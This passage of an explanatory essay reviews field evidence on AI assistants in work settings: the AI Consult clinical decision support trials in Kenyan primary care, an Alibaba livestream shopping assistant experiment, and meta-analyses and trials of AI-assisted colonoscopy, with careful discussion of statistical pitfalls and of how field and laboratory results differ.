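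Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the introduction of AI Consult at 15 clinics, which gave it to a randomly chosen half of their clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the assistant rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by these doctors, fell from about 57% to 50%.

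In the first month, clinicians often failed to act on the software's warnings. Visits ended with an unresolved red warning only slightly less often when clinicians could see the warnings than when the software recorded them without showing them. Some warnings were slow to appear, and others came too late because the clinician wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

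Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning then fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, though the first estimate is uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero.

Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which is a serious drawback in a busy clinic. Patients did not clearly recover better. Eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

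Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, designed mainly to measure patients' results. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If its patients were more likely to report problems for reasons unrelated to AI Consult, the raw totals would make the tool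 look worse than it was. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure is the reduction in adjusted odds, not in the raw failure rate.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few assistants could halve a rate that depends so much on the illness and on what patients do at home. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial still makes a large benefit unlikely, because the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

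The process measures were better. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The trial found no clear improvement, for example, in the correct use of antibiotics or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Patients with AI-assisted clinicians did spend about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which was more than the 4 cents the AI cost per patient.

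The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of these warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. Good warnings therefore often had less effect than they could have.

Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult before, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and took place at nearly the same clinics. If some clinicians changed groups, what they had learned would have made the two groups more alike.

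Even a final result can mislead if it depends on patients' judgment. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. Patients may have expected medicine and left satisfied when they got it. If so, preventing unnecessary prescriptions could make an assistant look worse on this measure.

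### Answers for shoppers during a livestream

In livestream shopping, a presenter shows products on video while viewers ask questions in a chat. One presenter can't answer thousands of viewers, but an AI assistant can answer their questions individually. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant in a randomised experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*. The experiment took place on Alibaba, according to the University of Miami (2025), where one of the researchers works. The assistant increased sales by 3% and reduced the return rate by 12.55%.

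The lower return rate makes the higher sales more convincing evidence that shoppers benefited. An assistant that only talked people into buying would probably increase returns. If viewers normally bought 1,000 products and returned 20%, they would keep 800. With the assistant, they would buy 1,030 and return about 17.5%, so they would keep 850, or 6% more. The researchers think shoppers felt better informed, but neither sales nor returns measure whether people were glad they had bought something.

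The help may also have a social downside. In *The Role of AI Assistants in Online Shopping Platforms*, an earlier version of the study, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) found that shoppers who interacted with the assistant expressed less affection and positive emotion. Presenters might lose some of their appeal if viewers talk to software instead, though shoppers who only want a product detail, such as a jacket's size, may not mind.

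### Where field and laboratory results differ

Some benefits are larger in the field than a one-hour study would suggest, because workers and employers have time to adapt. At Penda, a study that stopped after the first month would have found little effect on treatment. The clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits with a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. The 2024 version of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's paper also reports evidence that the assistant helped workers learn and improved their English.

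Help with one part of a job can also affect the rest. Alibaba's assistant mainly helped at the beginning of a chat, but agents who used it also replied faster near the end, when it no longer made suggestions. A laboratory task that stopped once the agent had identified the problem would not show this.

Field trials can also detect benefits that are worthwhile but too small to show up in a laboratory study. A study of two dozen tutors teaching one lesson each would not detect a rise in the pass rate from 62% to 66%. But Wang and colleagues estimate that Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year, so even a modest gain may be good value.

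In other respects, field results fall short of laboratory results. Laboratory participants usually try the assistant because that is what they came to do, whereas tutors and support agents left it unused in more than 70% of the sessions or chats where they had access. Skilled workers may also gain little or do worse, as Alibaba's best agents and the experienced developers in METR's first trial did. A laboratory study that recruits beginners would overestimate the benefit for skilled workers. And the more other things affect a final result, the less it will reflect an improvement in the worker's actions.

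### Polyp detection in trials and in routine practice

Colonoscopy is a useful test of how well a benefit persists outside favourable conditions, because researchers have run dozens of trials of one kind of live help. A doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, while software marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* compares the software to a second observer and estimates that doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

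*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that combined 44 randomised trials. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. In trials where each patient had two examinations in a row, the first examination missed 16.1% of adenomas with the software and 35.3% without it.

The second comparison may exaggerate the benefit. In a common version of this design, the second examination uses the other method. Suppose doctors find 70% of the adenomas present without the software and 80% with it. If there are 100 adenomas and the unaided examination comes first, doctors find 70, then use the software to find 24 of the remaining 30, so the measured miss rate is 24/94, or 26%. In the reverse order, they find 80 and then 14, so the measured miss rate is 14/94, or 15%. The true miss rates are 30%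 and 20%, so the software prevents a third of the misses but appears to prevent over 40%.

A trial in ordinary medical practices found a much smaller benefit. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten doctors, each with more than ten years of experience, examined 914 patients at five outpatient centres. They found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it (p = 0.656). Such experienced doctors may have had less to gain, but the result is also compatible with the average benefit in the 44 trials, a relative increase of 21%, which would have raised these doctors' rate by about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the trial's figures, runs from about −4.5 to +7.7 points.

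This was still a randomised trial. Studies of routine practice usually compare examinations before and after a hospital installs the software, or hospitals that have it with hospitals that don't. They can include every doctor and patient, but patients may change from one year to the next, and a hospital that buys the software may also have better doctors or equipment.

The benefit itself could also be smaller in routine use. Doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting what they find, so they may look more carefully when the software marks something. In a busy clinic, they may dismiss marks after several false alarms. Doctors who volunteer for a trial may also be more interested in the software than their colleagues are. A smaller benefit in routine data could therefore reflect less attentive use of the software, an unfair comparison, or both.

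The number of adenomas found is also a process measure, since the purpose of screening is to prevent cancer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, an older review, found a significant increase in adenoma detection in 10 of 15 trials. It also notes criticism that many systems have shown no effect on advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous. Doctors may rarely miss advanced adenomas because they tend to be larger. They are also less common, so the trials may have been too small to show a benefit. If the extra adenomas found are mostly small ones that would never have caused harm, patients undergo more removals for little gain.

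Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at finding adenomas without it. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, conducted at several colonoscopy centres, when they warn that reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. That study was observational, so any fall in unaided detection could have other causes. Once a centre has the software, doctors may use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the other patients. Doctors might also be busier than before.

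A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for several months, then switch it off for everyone and compare what the two groups find. The same test would suit AI Consult. Penda's clinicians received fewer initial red warnings over time, which suggests that they were learning rather than losing skill, but they still had the assistant and knew that it would check their notes.
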